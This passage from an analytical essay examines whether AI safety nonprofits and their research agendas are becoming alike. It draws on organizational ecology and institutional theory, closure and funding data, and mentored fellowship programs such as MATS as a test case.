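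The first year had only 34 papers, so sorting a few of them differently could change that result. Conference papers also seem to miss much of the work that nonprofits such as Redwood Research do. Silva found two papers on AI control in six years, while Arb Research lists 22 outputs on it for a single year. The two may define control differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

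The better evidence of narrowing comes from two studies of AI research, neither of which measured safety nonprofits. Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six universities. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while work on problems that appear in use, such as bias, declined. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) studied AI research as a whole and found that the variety of topics grew, then leveled off and perhaps began to shrink. This result held after an adjustment for the large share of recent papers. The companies' narrowing is weak evidence about nonprofits because companies share a commercial motive that nonprofits lack.

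### What researchers report

People inside the field have described divergence. In *Research Reflections*, Demski (2025) looked back on a decade of AI safety work in which research partnerships began with a sense of a common project and then slowly drifted apart. Demski argued that because the field has no agreed framework, researchers have to judge their progress by their own taste, and two collaborators eventually disagree deeply about taste and go separate ways.

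Demski also reported that, in the spring of 2025, several colleagues who work on the theory of agents seemed to have reached "a shared space" from different starting points. One of them had extended another's mathematics despite disagreeing with some of his philosophy. Demski cautioned that others might not share this impression. The impression concerns ideas among a small circle of theorists, so it is only weak evidence of how nonprofits choose their programs.

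*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) summarizes interviews with 17 experts about how they expected AI to develop and what the safety community should do. It found the field more divided on many important questions than an outsider might infer. One round of interviews can't show a trend, but it is a reason to distrust an outsider's impression that everyone agrees.

The evidence on research agendas leans weakly against convergence. The best evidence for convergence is that most newer technical groups study language models, but a common cause could easily explain that. None of these counts covers program formats, where the resemblance is most visible, and a count of fellowships could well show convergence. It therefore makes more sense to test the competitive and institutional explanations on a particular practice whose spread has been documented than on the field as a whole.

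### Ways to misread a count

Convergence depends on shares across the whole population, so counting papers on one topic can't reveal it. In Silva's data, interpretability and related work grew from 19 papers in 2020 to about 417 in 2025, yet their share of safety research fell. Agent foundations can seem to have nearly vanished because research on other topics grew so much, but its number of papers rose from six to about eight.

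Variety inside organizations can also pass for variety between them. Suppose two nonprofits of equal size publish on two topics. If each specializes in one topic, the effective number for all their papers together is 2. If both split their work evenly between the topics, it is still 2, although the two organizations are now identical. For organizations of equal size, dividing separates the cases:

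variety between organizations = effective number for all papers / effective number inside a typical organization

The specialists score 2 / 1 = 2 and the generalists 2 / 2 = 1. If each specialist also took up the other's topic, both would become more varied internally and more like each other. Neither the September 2025 list, because it gives each group one category, nor pooled counts of papers can show this change.

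Unpublished work is the hardest to account for. Arb Research names a few groups, including the company Conjecture, that were active in 2025 but had no public technical safety output that it knew of. It also says it mostly captures work on problems clear enough to write a paper about. Exploratory projects are less likely to meet that standard, so groups may look more alike in public than they are. A change in publication habits can therefore look like a change in agenda. If five nonprofits stopped publishing their stranger projects but kept working on them, a count of papers would show convergence even though records of how staff spent their time would show no change in the research.

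## Testing for selection: closures, growth and new organizations

A practice can become more common because organizations without it close, because existing organizations adopt it, or because new organizations start with it. *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990) sets out the classical ecological view that populations change mostly through foundings and closures. If that held for AI safety nonprofits, mentored fellowships would have spread mainly because nonprofits with them opened and nonprofits without them closed. Anyone with a dated list of nonprofits can check this by measuring how much of the rise came from closures, adoption and new organizations.

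### Splitting a rise into exit, adaptation and entry

Suppose 8 of 20 nonprofits run a mentored fellowship. Over five years, two of the other 12 close, another two start a fellowship, and 32 new nonprofits open, 25 of them with a fellowship.

| Step | Nonprofits with a fellowship | Share | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 8 of 20 | 40.0% | |
| Two non-users close (exit) | 8 of 18 | 44.4% | +4.4 |
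| Two survivors switch (adaptation) | 10 of 18 | 55.6% | +11.1 |
| 32 newcomers open (entry) | 35 of 50 | 70.0% | +14.4 |

Newcomers account for almost half of the 30-point rise, and closures for about a seventh. These shares depend slightly on the order in which the changes are counted. If the two survivors' switches are counted before the closures, adaptation contributes 10 points and closures 5.6, so a comparison between practices should use the same order for each.

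The last step follows a simple formula:

entry effect = newcomers' share of the final population × (newcomers' rate − survivors' rate)

Here that is 0.64 × (78.1 − 55.6), or 14.4 points. If the newcomers had run fellowships at the same rate as the survivors, their entry would not have changed the share, no matter how many there were.

The split shows where to look for a cause, although either explanation could account for each of the three parts.

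### How often safety groups close

In the September 2025 list of 70 technical AI safety groups, the newer groups cover more research categories than the older ones. The list also records three closures, all in 2024: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the Alignment Research Group at New York University. The groups' years of operation, counted from founding to closure, or to 2025 for those still open, total 280, which gives a closure rate of about 1.1 percent a year (3 / 280).

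Closures at that rate can hardly change what a field looks like. If 40 of 100 groups use a practice and one group closes each year for five years, the share using it would rise only to 40 of 95, or 42 percent, even if all five closed groups were non-users.

New organizations could have a much larger effect. Of the 70 groups, 54 were founded in 2021 or later, and these make up 53 of the 67 groups not marked as closed on the list, or 79 percent. If these newer groups used a practice 20 points more often than the older surviving groups did, they would raise the share of groups using it by about 16 points.

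The list may well miss closures, though. Its compiler found groups through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites, so a group whose website had disappeared would be easy to miss. The list goes back to 2000 but has no closure before 2024. If it missed ten groups that each closed after two years, the rate would be 13 / 300, or 4.3 percent. The count of active groups is also uncertain, because the compiler gives it as 68, but 70 minus 3 is 67. The staff totals do fit three closures, since the three groups had 25 staff and the total falls from 645 to 620 without them.

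Most of the groups have also had little time to fail. The 54 newer ones were about two years old on average. Singh and Lumsden review many studies in which young organizations fail more often than old ones, a pattern called the liability of newness, but they also cite work showing that what an organization starts with can change this pattern. A nonprofit with a three-year grant has little reason to close in its second year, even if its research is weak. A low closure rate in 2025 therefore doesn't rule out many closures later.

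### Why the three groups left the list

Only one of the three actually closed. MIRI is still open, but it ended most of its technical program and moved into policy and communications. The companion list of policy groups includes it as an advocacy organization founded in 2024, so the two lists count MIRI's adaptation as both a closure and a founding.

MIRI started scaling back its research in late 2020. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster." Lack of money doesn't explain the change. MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years, and it did not know whether the funders of its old research would pay for the new work.

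This looks like learning from performance, and funder pressure explains it poorly. But MIRI's leaders were judging the research against how soon they expected dangerous AI to arrive, and good research can still be too slow. Their choice of what to do next was also a response to a change that every nonprofit could see. Earlier in 2024, MIRI's chief executive wrote that events such as the release of ChatGPT had led to much more discussion of extinction risk, including among policymakers.

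The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its website attributes the closure to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining contracts. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Pablo, 2024) includes extracts from a final report by Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the institute. Sandberg wrote that the institute had put too little effort into university politics and had several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. It had also deliberately given little weight to credentials and mainstream acceptance.

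Poor research is an unlikely reason for the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute. Oxford's statement, reproduced in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, credited the institute with "an important contribution to the study of the future of humanity," but this is weak evidence because universities seldom criticize a center while closing it. The funding is stronger evidence, since Open Philanthropy had granted the institute £13.3 million in 2018 and much of it remained unspent because of the faculty's limits on hiring. The institute lost its host despite having a willing funder, which looks more like a loss of legitimacy than a failure of research. A former staff member, commenting on the extracts, expected that the institute's poor handling of its relationship with the university was the largest single cause.

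The closure also did little to stop the institute's ideas from spreading. Its AI governance program had already become a separate organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Sandberg remarked that the institute had been very fit in a biological sense because it left so many successors. A researcher counting organizations would therefore record the institute as a failure, even though it might count as a success if measured by the spread of its research topics.

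New York University's group is still active. NYU (2026) announced in July that Microsoft had chosen the group for an alliance of outside teams that test AI systems, and had given it $25,000. The list's entry probably reflects a change of leadership. Sam Bowman, who led the group from 2022 to 2024, is on long-term leave from the university and works at Anthropic. On the university's *Advising and Admissions* page, Bowman told applicants for 2023 to 2025 to try the group's other senior researchers.

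With these corrections, the list contains one closure in about 280 organization-years, or 0.4 percent a year. A conflict with a host university caused that closure.

### Closures and mergers since 2025

Some groups missing from both lists did run out of money. One was Arkose, which held one-on-one calls to draw experienced machine learning professionals into safety research and closed in 2025. It spoke with 311 professionals, and 52 percent gave feedback straight after their first call. Of those, 78 percent said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, or about 41 percent of everyone called. Opinions given right after a friendly call are weak evidence of technical performance because they don't show whether people went on to do safety research.

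Funders may have rejected Arkose for that reason, but they didn't tell its staff. Arkose had applied to all the major funders interested in its kind of work and received little or no feedback. The staff chose to close rather than make massive changes in the hope of pleasing funders. This is selection on funder approval, but nobody outside the foundations can tell whether funders also selected on performance. The lack of feedback also makes it harder for other directors to learn from the closure, because they can't tell what Arkose did wrong, if anything.

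The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for strong safety laws, also closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. It had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. In *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a former employee gives reasons of both kinds for the closure. The center hired too quickly, put people in roles that did not suit them, and lost two members of its founding team early. The writer also estimates that major funders employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, and says they probably favor the kinds of work and people they know.

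The writer, a former employee of the center, first assumed that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy, but gave more weight to the center's own mistakes after several people familiar with the funding disagreed. Because a former employee has reason to defend the center, this change of mind is some evidence for the competitive explanation. However, it is only evidence about the center's management. The writer says nobody really knows whether the lobbying made AI safer.

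AI Safety Support, which helped newcomers enter the field, also shut down, and a commenter on its announcement attributed the closure entirely to a lack of funding. These cases show that the list understates the true closure rate, but a better estimate would require a full list of the groups that were open at the same time.

Resolution, originally called Sequent, is the closest case to a merger. The nonprofit aims to align AI far more capable than people. According to Built In's *Resolution* profile, researchers from Timaeus, an interpretability nonprofit, and from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute founded it in May 2026 with $160 million. Many of its staff had already been doing alignment research together elsewhere, so counting Resolution only as a new entrant would overstate how much of the field is new.

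Funders can close too. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund are shutting it down. They will oversee the spending of up to three quarters of the remaining money, and the rest will fund the first grants of its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds set up to support early-stage projects. A small nonprofit whose work appealed to the old fund's managers now has to persuade other grantmakers, and could fail even if its work doesn't change.

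Organizations also outlive their research agendas. Arb Research's *Methodology* page describes a "Graveyard" for agendas that its reviewers know to be inactive. A nonprofit that abandons three agendas but stays open does not add to the closure rate.

### Which organizations grow

Selection can work through growth even if no organization closes. Suppose four of ten nonprofits run fellowships, and each of the ten has ten staff. If those four double in size and the rest stay the same, the share of staff who work at a nonprofit with a fellowship rises from 40 percent to 57 percent (80 of 140). A study that counts only organizations would miss this change, because the share of nonprofits with a fellowship is still 40 percent.

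Growth in AI safety depends heavily on what the largest funder decides. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI and plans to roughly triple its capacity. Epoch's renewal is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years, and would raise that funding to at least 2.7 times its earlier yearly average.

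The post cites Redwood's record of pioneering research agendas such as AI control, and a foundation that rewards such a record may be selecting for good research. But an agenda counts as pioneering when others take it up, and they may do so because it works or because an admired group works on it. Some of the initiative for growth also came from grantmakers, and the post's author is proud of cases in which they encouraged grantees to bring bigger plans.

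Support from several funders would be better evidence if each had judged the work separately. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces such support, but the total isn't enough to tell whether each funder made its own judgment.

A proper test would record how well each nonprofit's results had held up when others checked them, and how well known it was among grantmakers, before its funding rose. It would then follow staff numbers for some years. If obscure groups with reliable results grew faster than famous groups with unreliable ones, that would favor the competitive explanation. The September 2025 list can't support this test because it gives staff numbers for only one date.

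### What new organizations start from

Founders choose a research topic, a legal form and a way of training people before they have any results of their own. They can learn from other organizations' results, but they can also copy whatever looks established. Singh and Lumsden describe a theory in which each new organization signals to other founders that a niche is fertile, meaning that resources are available there. A dozen new fellowship programs would show a founder that somebody pays for fellowships, but wouldn't show whether fellowships work.

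Funders also choose which organizations come into existence. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, which it launched in 2026, is a call for people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives. It publishes a list of ideas and pays a bounty to people who refer successful founders. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the project set out three sizes of grant:

| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
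| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months to develop an idea and build a team |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months to launch and grow an organization |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | A large new organization, or expansion of one with a strong record |

Founders may propose ideas that are not on the list, but Coefficient Giving automatically filters out proposals not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI. It also warns founders to expect little feedback on whether their work is succeeding.

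Sometimes a funder designs an organization before finding its founder. lukeprog (2025), who leads Coefficient Giving's team on AI governance and policy, calls this "active grantmaking" in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. Staff work out what kind of organization would fill an important gap, search for a suitable founder, and persuade that person to accept the funding and build it. The founder's strengths and views then reshape the plan.

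This makes entry difficult to interpret. In the worked example, 25 of 32 newcomers ran fellowships. Suppose 80 would-be founders had applied for money, half of them planning fellowships, and a funder had approved 25 of the fellowships and 7 of the other projects. The funder would have produced the whole imbalance, since the founders were evenly divided. Researchers who study foundings usually leave out attempts that never became working organizations, as Singh and Lumsden point out, so their data would contain only the 32. They would also need the rejected applications to separate founders' choices from funders' choices.

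Active grantmaking can also add variety. The gaps lukeprog lists include software to keep AI models from being stolen, technology for verifying international treaties, and better systems for reporting incidents. Funding one organization for each would increase the variety of topics, but the organizations might still become alike in structure, since they would all have gone through the same pitch meetings and grant stages. A study of Tailwind's grantees should therefore compare their topics and structures with those of organizations that started without its money.

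The new organizations from one startup program work on quite different topics. Catalyze's *Introducing 11 New AI Safety Organizations* includes Luthien, which turns existing research on AI control into usable products, and Live Theory, which is developing a new research method. AI Leadership Collective runs fellowships for employees of leading AI companies. So at least some founders start from a familiar template, while others try to avoid one.

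Fellowships can also influence entry more directly. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement in which fellows work as junior grantmakers and help plan new organizations. Former fellows could bring the field's professional norms into grantmaking, but they may also have seen firsthand whether the fellowship format works.

### Surviving without performing better

Research on other nonprofits shows that selection can favor organizations that outsiders accept as legitimate. Singh, Tucker and House (1986), in *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness*, studied voluntary social service organizations in Toronto, where Tucker, Singh and Meinhard (1990) counted 451 that started between 1970 and 1982. The 1986 study asked whether young organizations die because outsiders don't yet accept them or because their staff haven't yet learned to work together. Organizations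 with a listing in the community directory, a charitable registration number or a larger founding board had significantly lower death rates. Most internal changes made no difference, although replacing the chief executive lowered the death rate.

These results favor the institutional explanation, but better-run organizations may have found it easier to get a listing or attract board members, and charitable registration has practical benefits for fundraising. The study also compared legitimacy with internal coordination rather than with the quality of services, so it doesn't show that the survivors helped their clients less than the organizations that closed.

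Among child care organizations in Toronto between 1971 and 1987, those with links to established institutions were more likely to survive, and their advantage grew as competition became more intense. The size of the advantage depended on the kind of organization and on how legitimate the links themselves were. Because competition can make connections more valuable, strong competition for grants among safety nonprofits does not prove that the best research gets funded.

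Selection can even make research worse. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) used a computer model of competing laboratories, whose success depends on publication, to show that this can happen without anyone cheating or planning it. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* summarizes the central finding that rewarding the number of publications can lower the overall quality of research and increase the rate of false discoveries.

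A simpler calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose careful laboratories publish two papers a year and hasty ones publish four, and each laboratory trains new laboratory heads in proportion to its papers. The new heads keep the methods they learned. The odds that a laboratory is hasty then double each generation. If the hasty share starts at 10 percent, it rises to 18, 31, 47 and 64 percent over four generations, even though no laboratory changes its methods.

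Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed 60 years of behavioral science and found that statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, had not improved despite repeated warnings that it was too low. This result fits their model but doesn't prove that selection was the cause, since ignorance or a lack of money for larger studies could also keep power low.

Safety nonprofits differ from university laboratories in ways that could weaken the effect. Many of their results appear as blog posts, and a grantmaker can read one good paper and ignore ten bad ones. The effect would return if grantmakers relied on something else that is easy to see and produce, such as the number of fellows trained. Funders can also change what they reward. The remedies in a later study, *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, include awarding some research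 money partly by chance, which weakens the link between a long list of publications and the next grant.

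## Testing who adopts a practice, when, and how fully

If few safety nonprofits close, most practices must spread because directors and founders choose them. Researchers can't observe their motives directly, but may be able to infer them from which nonprofits adopt a practice and when. For example, a nonprofit that starts a fellowship to relieve a shortage of trained researchers should have such a shortage, while one that wants to look like a serious organization may start a fellowship even if it has enough of them.

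### Need and the timing of adoption

Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) ran the classic test of this idea in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*. They followed the spread of civil service rules among American cities from 1880 to 1935. Under these rules, a city hired staff by examination instead of handing out jobs to political supporters.

Tolbert and Zucker compared when cities adopted the reform with characteristics that made them more likely to want it, such as size and share of immigrants. Where the state did not require the reform, these characteristics predicted which cities adopted it early but not which adopted it late. They concluded that the early cities, those that adopted it before about 1915, were trying to solve particular problems in their administrations. Later cities adopted it because by then a properly run city was expected to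 have it. In states that required the reform, it spread quickly, as one would expect under coercive pressure.

The same test would work on safety nonprofits if someone had the data. Suppose 40 nonprofits could run a fellowship, and 20 of them badly need trained researchers.

| Period | High-need nonprofits that start one | Low-need nonprofits that start one | Ratio of the rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
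| 2021–2023 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 4 |
| 2024–2026 | 6 of 12 (50%) | 9 of 18 (50%) | 1 |

High-need nonprofits are four times as likely as low-need ones to start a fellowship in the first period and equally likely in the second. The second row leaves out the ten nonprofits that already had a fellowship, so it compares only those that could still start one. Someone who looked only at adopters would see that 9 of the 15 late adopters are low-need and wrongly conclude that need had begun to discourage nonprofits from starting fellowships.

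The late adopters in the second row may have wanted legitimacy, but the same numbers could have other causes, such as a fall in the cost of the practice. Suppose a fellowship is worth $600,000 a year to a high-need nonprofit and $300,000 to a low-need one. While it costs $500,000 to run, only the high-need nonprofits gain from it. Once later founders can reuse the application forms, contracts and teaching materials, and the cost falls to $250,000, both kinds gain.

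Early adoption also changes which nonprofits are left to adopt. Perhaps the eight high-need nonprofits that started fellowships first were the ones with senior staff free to mentor. The other 12 still need trained researchers but have nobody to supervise them, so they start fellowships no more often than nonprofits without the need. Need would still strongly affect adoption among nonprofits able to run a fellowship.

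A measure of need can also become less accurate over time. A city's share of immigrants may have predicted political trouble better in 1890 than in 1925. For a safety nonprofit, unfilled research jobs might reflect the need for a fellowship in 2022 but not a later need for managers or grantmakers. Late adopters may also have learned from the results of earlier programs, which would produce the same pattern.

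Early adoption is easier to interpret than late adoption. If need predicts which organizations adopt a practice first, fashion is a poor explanation for their choice. The pattern among late adopters shows only that the original need no longer explains adoption, and identifying what does requires further evidence.

### Customized and standard versions

Some of that evidence comes from American hospitals, many of which had adopted total quality management, a set of methods for reducing errors and improving performance. In *Customization Or Conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) combined a survey with archival records on more than 2,700 hospitals to examine when each program began and what form it took. They found that early adopters customized the methods to gain efficiency, while later adopters took up the standard version and gained legitimacy from it.

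A hospital whose test results arrive late might use the methods mainly in its laboratory. Another might set up the same committees and training days as every other hospital, whatever its own problems are. A study that recorded only adoption dates would count both as adopters.

*Customization or conformity?*, AcaWiki's summary of the study, lists five hypotheses. The last two are the most useful here because they separate approval from performance. They predict that hospitals that conform more closely to the usual pattern should have more legitimacy but be less efficient. If late adopters had chosen the standard version because earlier hospitals had perfected it, those that conformed more closely should have been more efficient. AcaWiki reports strong support for the framework as a whole.

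Two other hypotheses concerned ties between hospitals, through alliances or membership of the same hospital system. Early adopters should conform less if they have more partners with a program, while late adopters should conform more. If hospitals simply copied their neighbors, ties would push both groups in the same direction. One possible explanation for the difference is that early partners swapped advice on how to adapt the methods, while later partners mostly showed each other what a normal program looked like.

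The study's findings have other possible explanations. The first hospitals had no standard version to follow, so they would have looked less conformist whatever their motives. Bad management might also have made some hospitals slow to adopt, quick to copy and inefficient. In that case copying would not have caused the inefficiency, and a large sample does not rule this out.

Anyone repeating the study on safety nonprofits could fairly easily record how closely each fellowship follows the usual format and whether funders think well of it. Efficiency would be the obstacle, because a fellowship's contribution to safety research has no measure comparable to a hospital's cost of treating patients. Without such a measure, researchers couldn't tell whether a late program that follows the standard format is sensibly using a proven design or seeking approval.

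### Nonprofits that did not become more alike

The studies of cities and hospitals suggest that legitimacy becomes the main reason for adopting a practice as the practice ages. Research that compared the competitive and institutional explanations among nonprofits supports the institutional explanation much less.

Kraatz and Zajac (1996), in *Exploring the limits of the new institutionalism*, followed 631 private liberal arts colleges from 1971 to 1986. These colleges traditionally teach subjects such as literature and philosophy rather than job skills. The institutional explanation therefore predicted that they would protect their traditional curriculum, or at least copy the most prestigious colleges. Many instead added professional and vocational programs, which went against their field's standards.

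Changes in what students wanted, along with local economic and demographic conditions, strongly predicted which colleges made unconventional changes. The colleges became less alike over the period and generally did not copy the most prestigious ones. The unconventional changes did not hurt enrollment or survival, and often helped.

This is a strong design because convention and demand favored opposite choices for the colleges. If a practice satisfies both, its adoption doesn't show which one the organization was responding to. A comparable test for safety nonprofits would need a practice that funders admire and users find useless, or the reverse. For example, the engineers who use a group's research might want working software while its funders prefer papers. If many such groups switched to software and kept growing, that would count heavily against the institutional explanation.

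But Kraatz and Zajac measured enrollment and survival, which depend on whether students come and pay. A college can fill an accounting course and teach it badly, so enrollment is closer to funder approval than to technical performance, although students, unlike funders, take the course themselves and can complain. The changes were also illegitimate only by the standards of liberal arts education. Parents and employers may have found an accounting degree more respectable than a philosophy degree, so a college that lost legitimacy with professors could have gained it with them.

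The colleges also faced what Kraatz and Zajac call "increasingly strong technical environments." Their results show that demand can overcome convention when customers pay fees and can go elsewhere. It's less clear what those results imply for a field where foundations pay and users get the work for free.

Christine Oliver (1988) studied voluntary social service organizations, which are more like safety nonprofits in this way. According to *Structural Isomorphism in Australian Non-profit Organizations* (Leiter, 2005), Oliver found considerable diversity in their centralization (how far a few people make the decisions), specialization (how finely staff divide the work) and formalization (how much the organization relies on written rules).

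Oliver tested whether organizations become alike by watching and pressuring each other, which should make those in contact more similar, or by facing the same conditions, which should make those in similar surroundings more similar. Her most surprising result was that organizations in contact were less similar than those that neither interacted nor shared similar constraints. She took this to mean that managers were maneuvering strategically instead of simply conforming. For example, two agencies that meet every month can agree that one will run the shelter and the other the job center.

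The result doesn't show whether contact makes agencies differ or whether agencies seek contact because they already differ. A shelter, for example, may work with a clinic because the clinic does something different. Oliver's measures also describe structure, and two agencies with different hierarchies can run the same program. Safety nonprofits could therefore differ in how they make decisions, consistent with her finding, while running nearly identical fellowships.

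Leiter ran a more direct test on 93 Australian nonprofits, interviewing each organization's chief decision maker by telephone in 2001 and 2002. The measures included the number of departments, levels of management, written documents about jobs, and the share of staff who worked full time. The nonprofits showed surprisingly little similarity. With few exceptions, those that were more dependent, more uncertain or more exposed to experts were no more alike than the rest.

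DiMaggio and Powell's hypotheses require that kind of comparison, but the data come from a single survey, so they can't show whether the organizations had been converging. Leiter also suspected that the nonprofit sector was the wrong group to examine. The sample contained 18 organizations in education, 14 in health care and 28 in community services, and a nonprofit school may copy other schools and ignore nonprofit hospitals. Safety nonprofits all work on much the same problem, talk to the same people and apply to the same funders, so the pressures could be strong among them even if they are weak across a whole country's charities.

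### Measures that fit several explanations

In *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge*, Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein (1999) reviewed research on DiMaggio and Powell's theory. Only one of 26 articles that tested the theory mentioned the distinction between competitive and institutional isomorphism. Mizruchi and Fein also criticized researchers for often treating measures that fit several mechanisms as evidence for one.

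Suppose a study finds that a safety nonprofit is twice as likely to start a fellowship once three of its peers have one. The nonprofit may have copied its peers, or a funder they all share may have asked each of them for a fellowship. Their directors may have trained in the same program, or each may have found separately that fellowships work. The number of peers with a fellowship would predict adoption in every case, so the finding alone doesn't show imitation. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017) note in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that imitation has received the most research attention of the three institutional pressures, so the literature may well overstate how common it is.

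Boxenbaum and Jonsson also object that most researchers assume organizations in a field become alike and then study why some practice spreads, while few check the assumption. They cite work on public organizations in the United Kingdom that separated two possible meanings of isomorphism, compliance with outside pressure and convergence on a common practice. The organizations scored high on compliance and much lower on convergence.

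For example, suppose a funder wants its grantees to score 10 on a scale of formal planning. Two grantees start at 0 and 4, and a year later they score 3 and 7. Both have moved three points towards the funder's target, but they are still four points apart. Researchers would therefore find strong institutional pressure if they measured compliance, but no convergence to explain if they measured the gap between the grantees.

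High pressure and widespread adoption can also occur together without being related. Leiter cites a study of nonprofit executives in one city that found strong outside pressure and heavy use of "rational management practices," but executives under more pressure did not use more of these practices. If the researcher had reported only the two averages, institutional pressure would have seemed to explain the adoption.

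A close look at why people adopt a practice sometimes gives better evidence. Leiter also cites an insider's account of how strategic planning spread through nonprofits in southeast Michigan in the 1980s. Funding agencies required it, consultants promoted it, and managers used it to show that they were competent. Meanwhile, business firms were losing enthusiasm for it, and it brought the nonprofits limited benefits. An insider can be wrong about other people's motives, but this account covers what funders demanded and what the practice achieved, which most statistical studies of adoption leave out. It is good evidence against the competitive explanation, though it does little to separate coercive, mimetic and normative pressure, since all three were at work.

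### Adopting a practice on paper

An organization that adopts a practice for appearance does not need to use it. Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to decouple their formal policies from their actual work whenever outside demands interfered with that work, because decoupling preserves both legitimacy and efficiency.

Decoupling works only while outsiders trust what the organization says about itself. Boxenbaum and Jonsson infer that a decoupled organization will avoid inspection or at least try to control it. Leiter describes a study of drug treatment organizations that did roughly this. The organizations appeared to conform to what each outside body wanted but carried on as before, and the outside bodies did not monitor their actual work.

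When an organization adopts a practice only on paper, the competitive explanation is harder to defend, because a practice can't improve work it doesn't affect. The evidence against that explanation is strongest when the organization had the means to use the practice and kept describing it to funders, but didn't change its daily work.

We can learn much less from full use of a practice, because DiMaggio and Powell expected institutional pressure to cause real internal change too. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite research finding that American employment equity laws led organizations to change their formal structure first and their practice later. A nonprofit might do the same. A director who starts a fellowship to please a foundation has to hire someone to run it, and that person will probably try to run it well.

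A program that exists mostly on paper is stronger evidence for the institutional explanation than a fully used program is for the competitive one. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of finding a program that exists mostly on paper is 0.4 under the institutional explanation and 0.1 under the competitive one. Finding such a program then favors the institutional explanation by 4 to 1. The probabilities of finding full use are 0.6 and 0.9, so full use favors the competitive explanation by only 1.5 to 1.

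The timing of the inspection also matters. If practice follows structure after a delay, an inspector will find decoupling in the first year but not in the fourth. Two visits would reveal more than one, especially if the funder showed no interest in the details between visits.

### Mentored fellowships as a test case

A study of fellowships must first decide which programs to count. A workable definition covers programs that admit a group of people for a fixed period, pay them, give each an experienced mentor and expect a piece of research at the end. If the definition included every internship, the practice would be far older than the field, because universities have run paid summer research placements for decades.

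On this definition, MATS was an early program in AI safety. It began in late 2021 as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. PIBBSS, which brings in researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences, held its first summer fellowship in 2022. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, started the Astra Fellowship in early 2024, and Anthropic began its own program in 2025. Founders could instead have built programs around teaching technical skills, as ARENA did and as Redwood Research did with MLAB, an intensive course it ran around the time MATS began.

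The early programs plausibly met a need. Few universities employed anyone who could supervise safety research, and a newcomer without a supervisor had to work alone or talk their way into a job. The need remained after MATS began. By 2023, people hiring in the field complained that MATS and other training programs had to reject many applicants who could have done useful work. A founder who started a fellowship that year could honestly cite a shortage of places.

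The number of applicants per place can overstate this shortage when the same people apply to several programs. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a program with 50 places, which is 20 applicants per place. A second program then opens with another 50 places, and the same 1,000 people apply to both. Each program can report 20 applicants per place, although the field now has only 10 people per place. With four such programs, the field would have 5 people per place, and each program would still report 20. Later founders could therefore cite overwhelming demand long after most of the shortage had gone.

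People also apply for the stipend, the city and the program's reputation. A better measure of need than the number of applications would be how many rejected applicants the mentors would gladly have taken if they had room. That number would also show whether places were the real shortage. If mentors are scarce, a new fellowship that recruits the same mentors as MATS mostly moves supervision from one program to another. Even with excellent fellows, it could add almost nothing to the number of researchers the field can train.

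| What to find out | Would suggest need | Would suggest copying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The founder's situation | Jobs or mentors going unused for lack of trained people | No shortage, or a shortage of something a fellowship does not supply |
| Applicants | Good candidates whom no other program had room for | Mostly people with offers from similar programs |
| Mentors | People who were not supervising anyone before | People who already mentor elsewhere |
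| Format | Length, size and teaching suited to the particular fellows | The usual length and stages, whoever the fellows are |
| Alternatives | The founder compared a fellowship with a course or grants | The founder never considered anything else |

The format row applies the hospital test to fellowships, and the programs' basic features provide a little evidence. PIBBSS adapted the format early, for researchers who knew another discipline well but very little about AI safety, which fits the pattern among the hospitals. Anthropic's program came late, but it initially lasted six months, about twice as long as the usual fellowship, and gave the company a close look at people it might hire. The AI Leadership Collective's fellowships also depart from the usual audience, since they are for employees of leading AI companies. These choices would be strange if late programs simply copied the standard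 version.

These programs do little to settle the matter. Anthropic is a company with its own staff to recruit, and a nonprofit with one large funder may behave differently. All of the programs also keep the most recognizable parts of the format, the selective cohort and the experienced mentor. Whether they count as customized or standard depends on how much weight one gives the parts they changed, and with so few programs, that decision could determine the result.

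Many of these programs could probably pass a test for decoupling, since fellows would notice if their mentors never appeared. But a program can deliver only part of what it promises. It might advertise a famous mentor who meets each fellow for half an hour a month, or offer a research project but assign work that the host's staff needed done anyway. Researchers could detect the first problem from records of mentors' hours and the second by asking fellows how they chose their projects. Even a program with attentive mentors might have started because its founder thought funders expected one.

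MATS reported in 2025 that about 80 percent of the people who had finished the program before that year were working in AI safety. This shows that former fellows get hired or find some other way to stay in the field. Placement results alone can't show whether the format works, because they don't measure whether fellows do good research.

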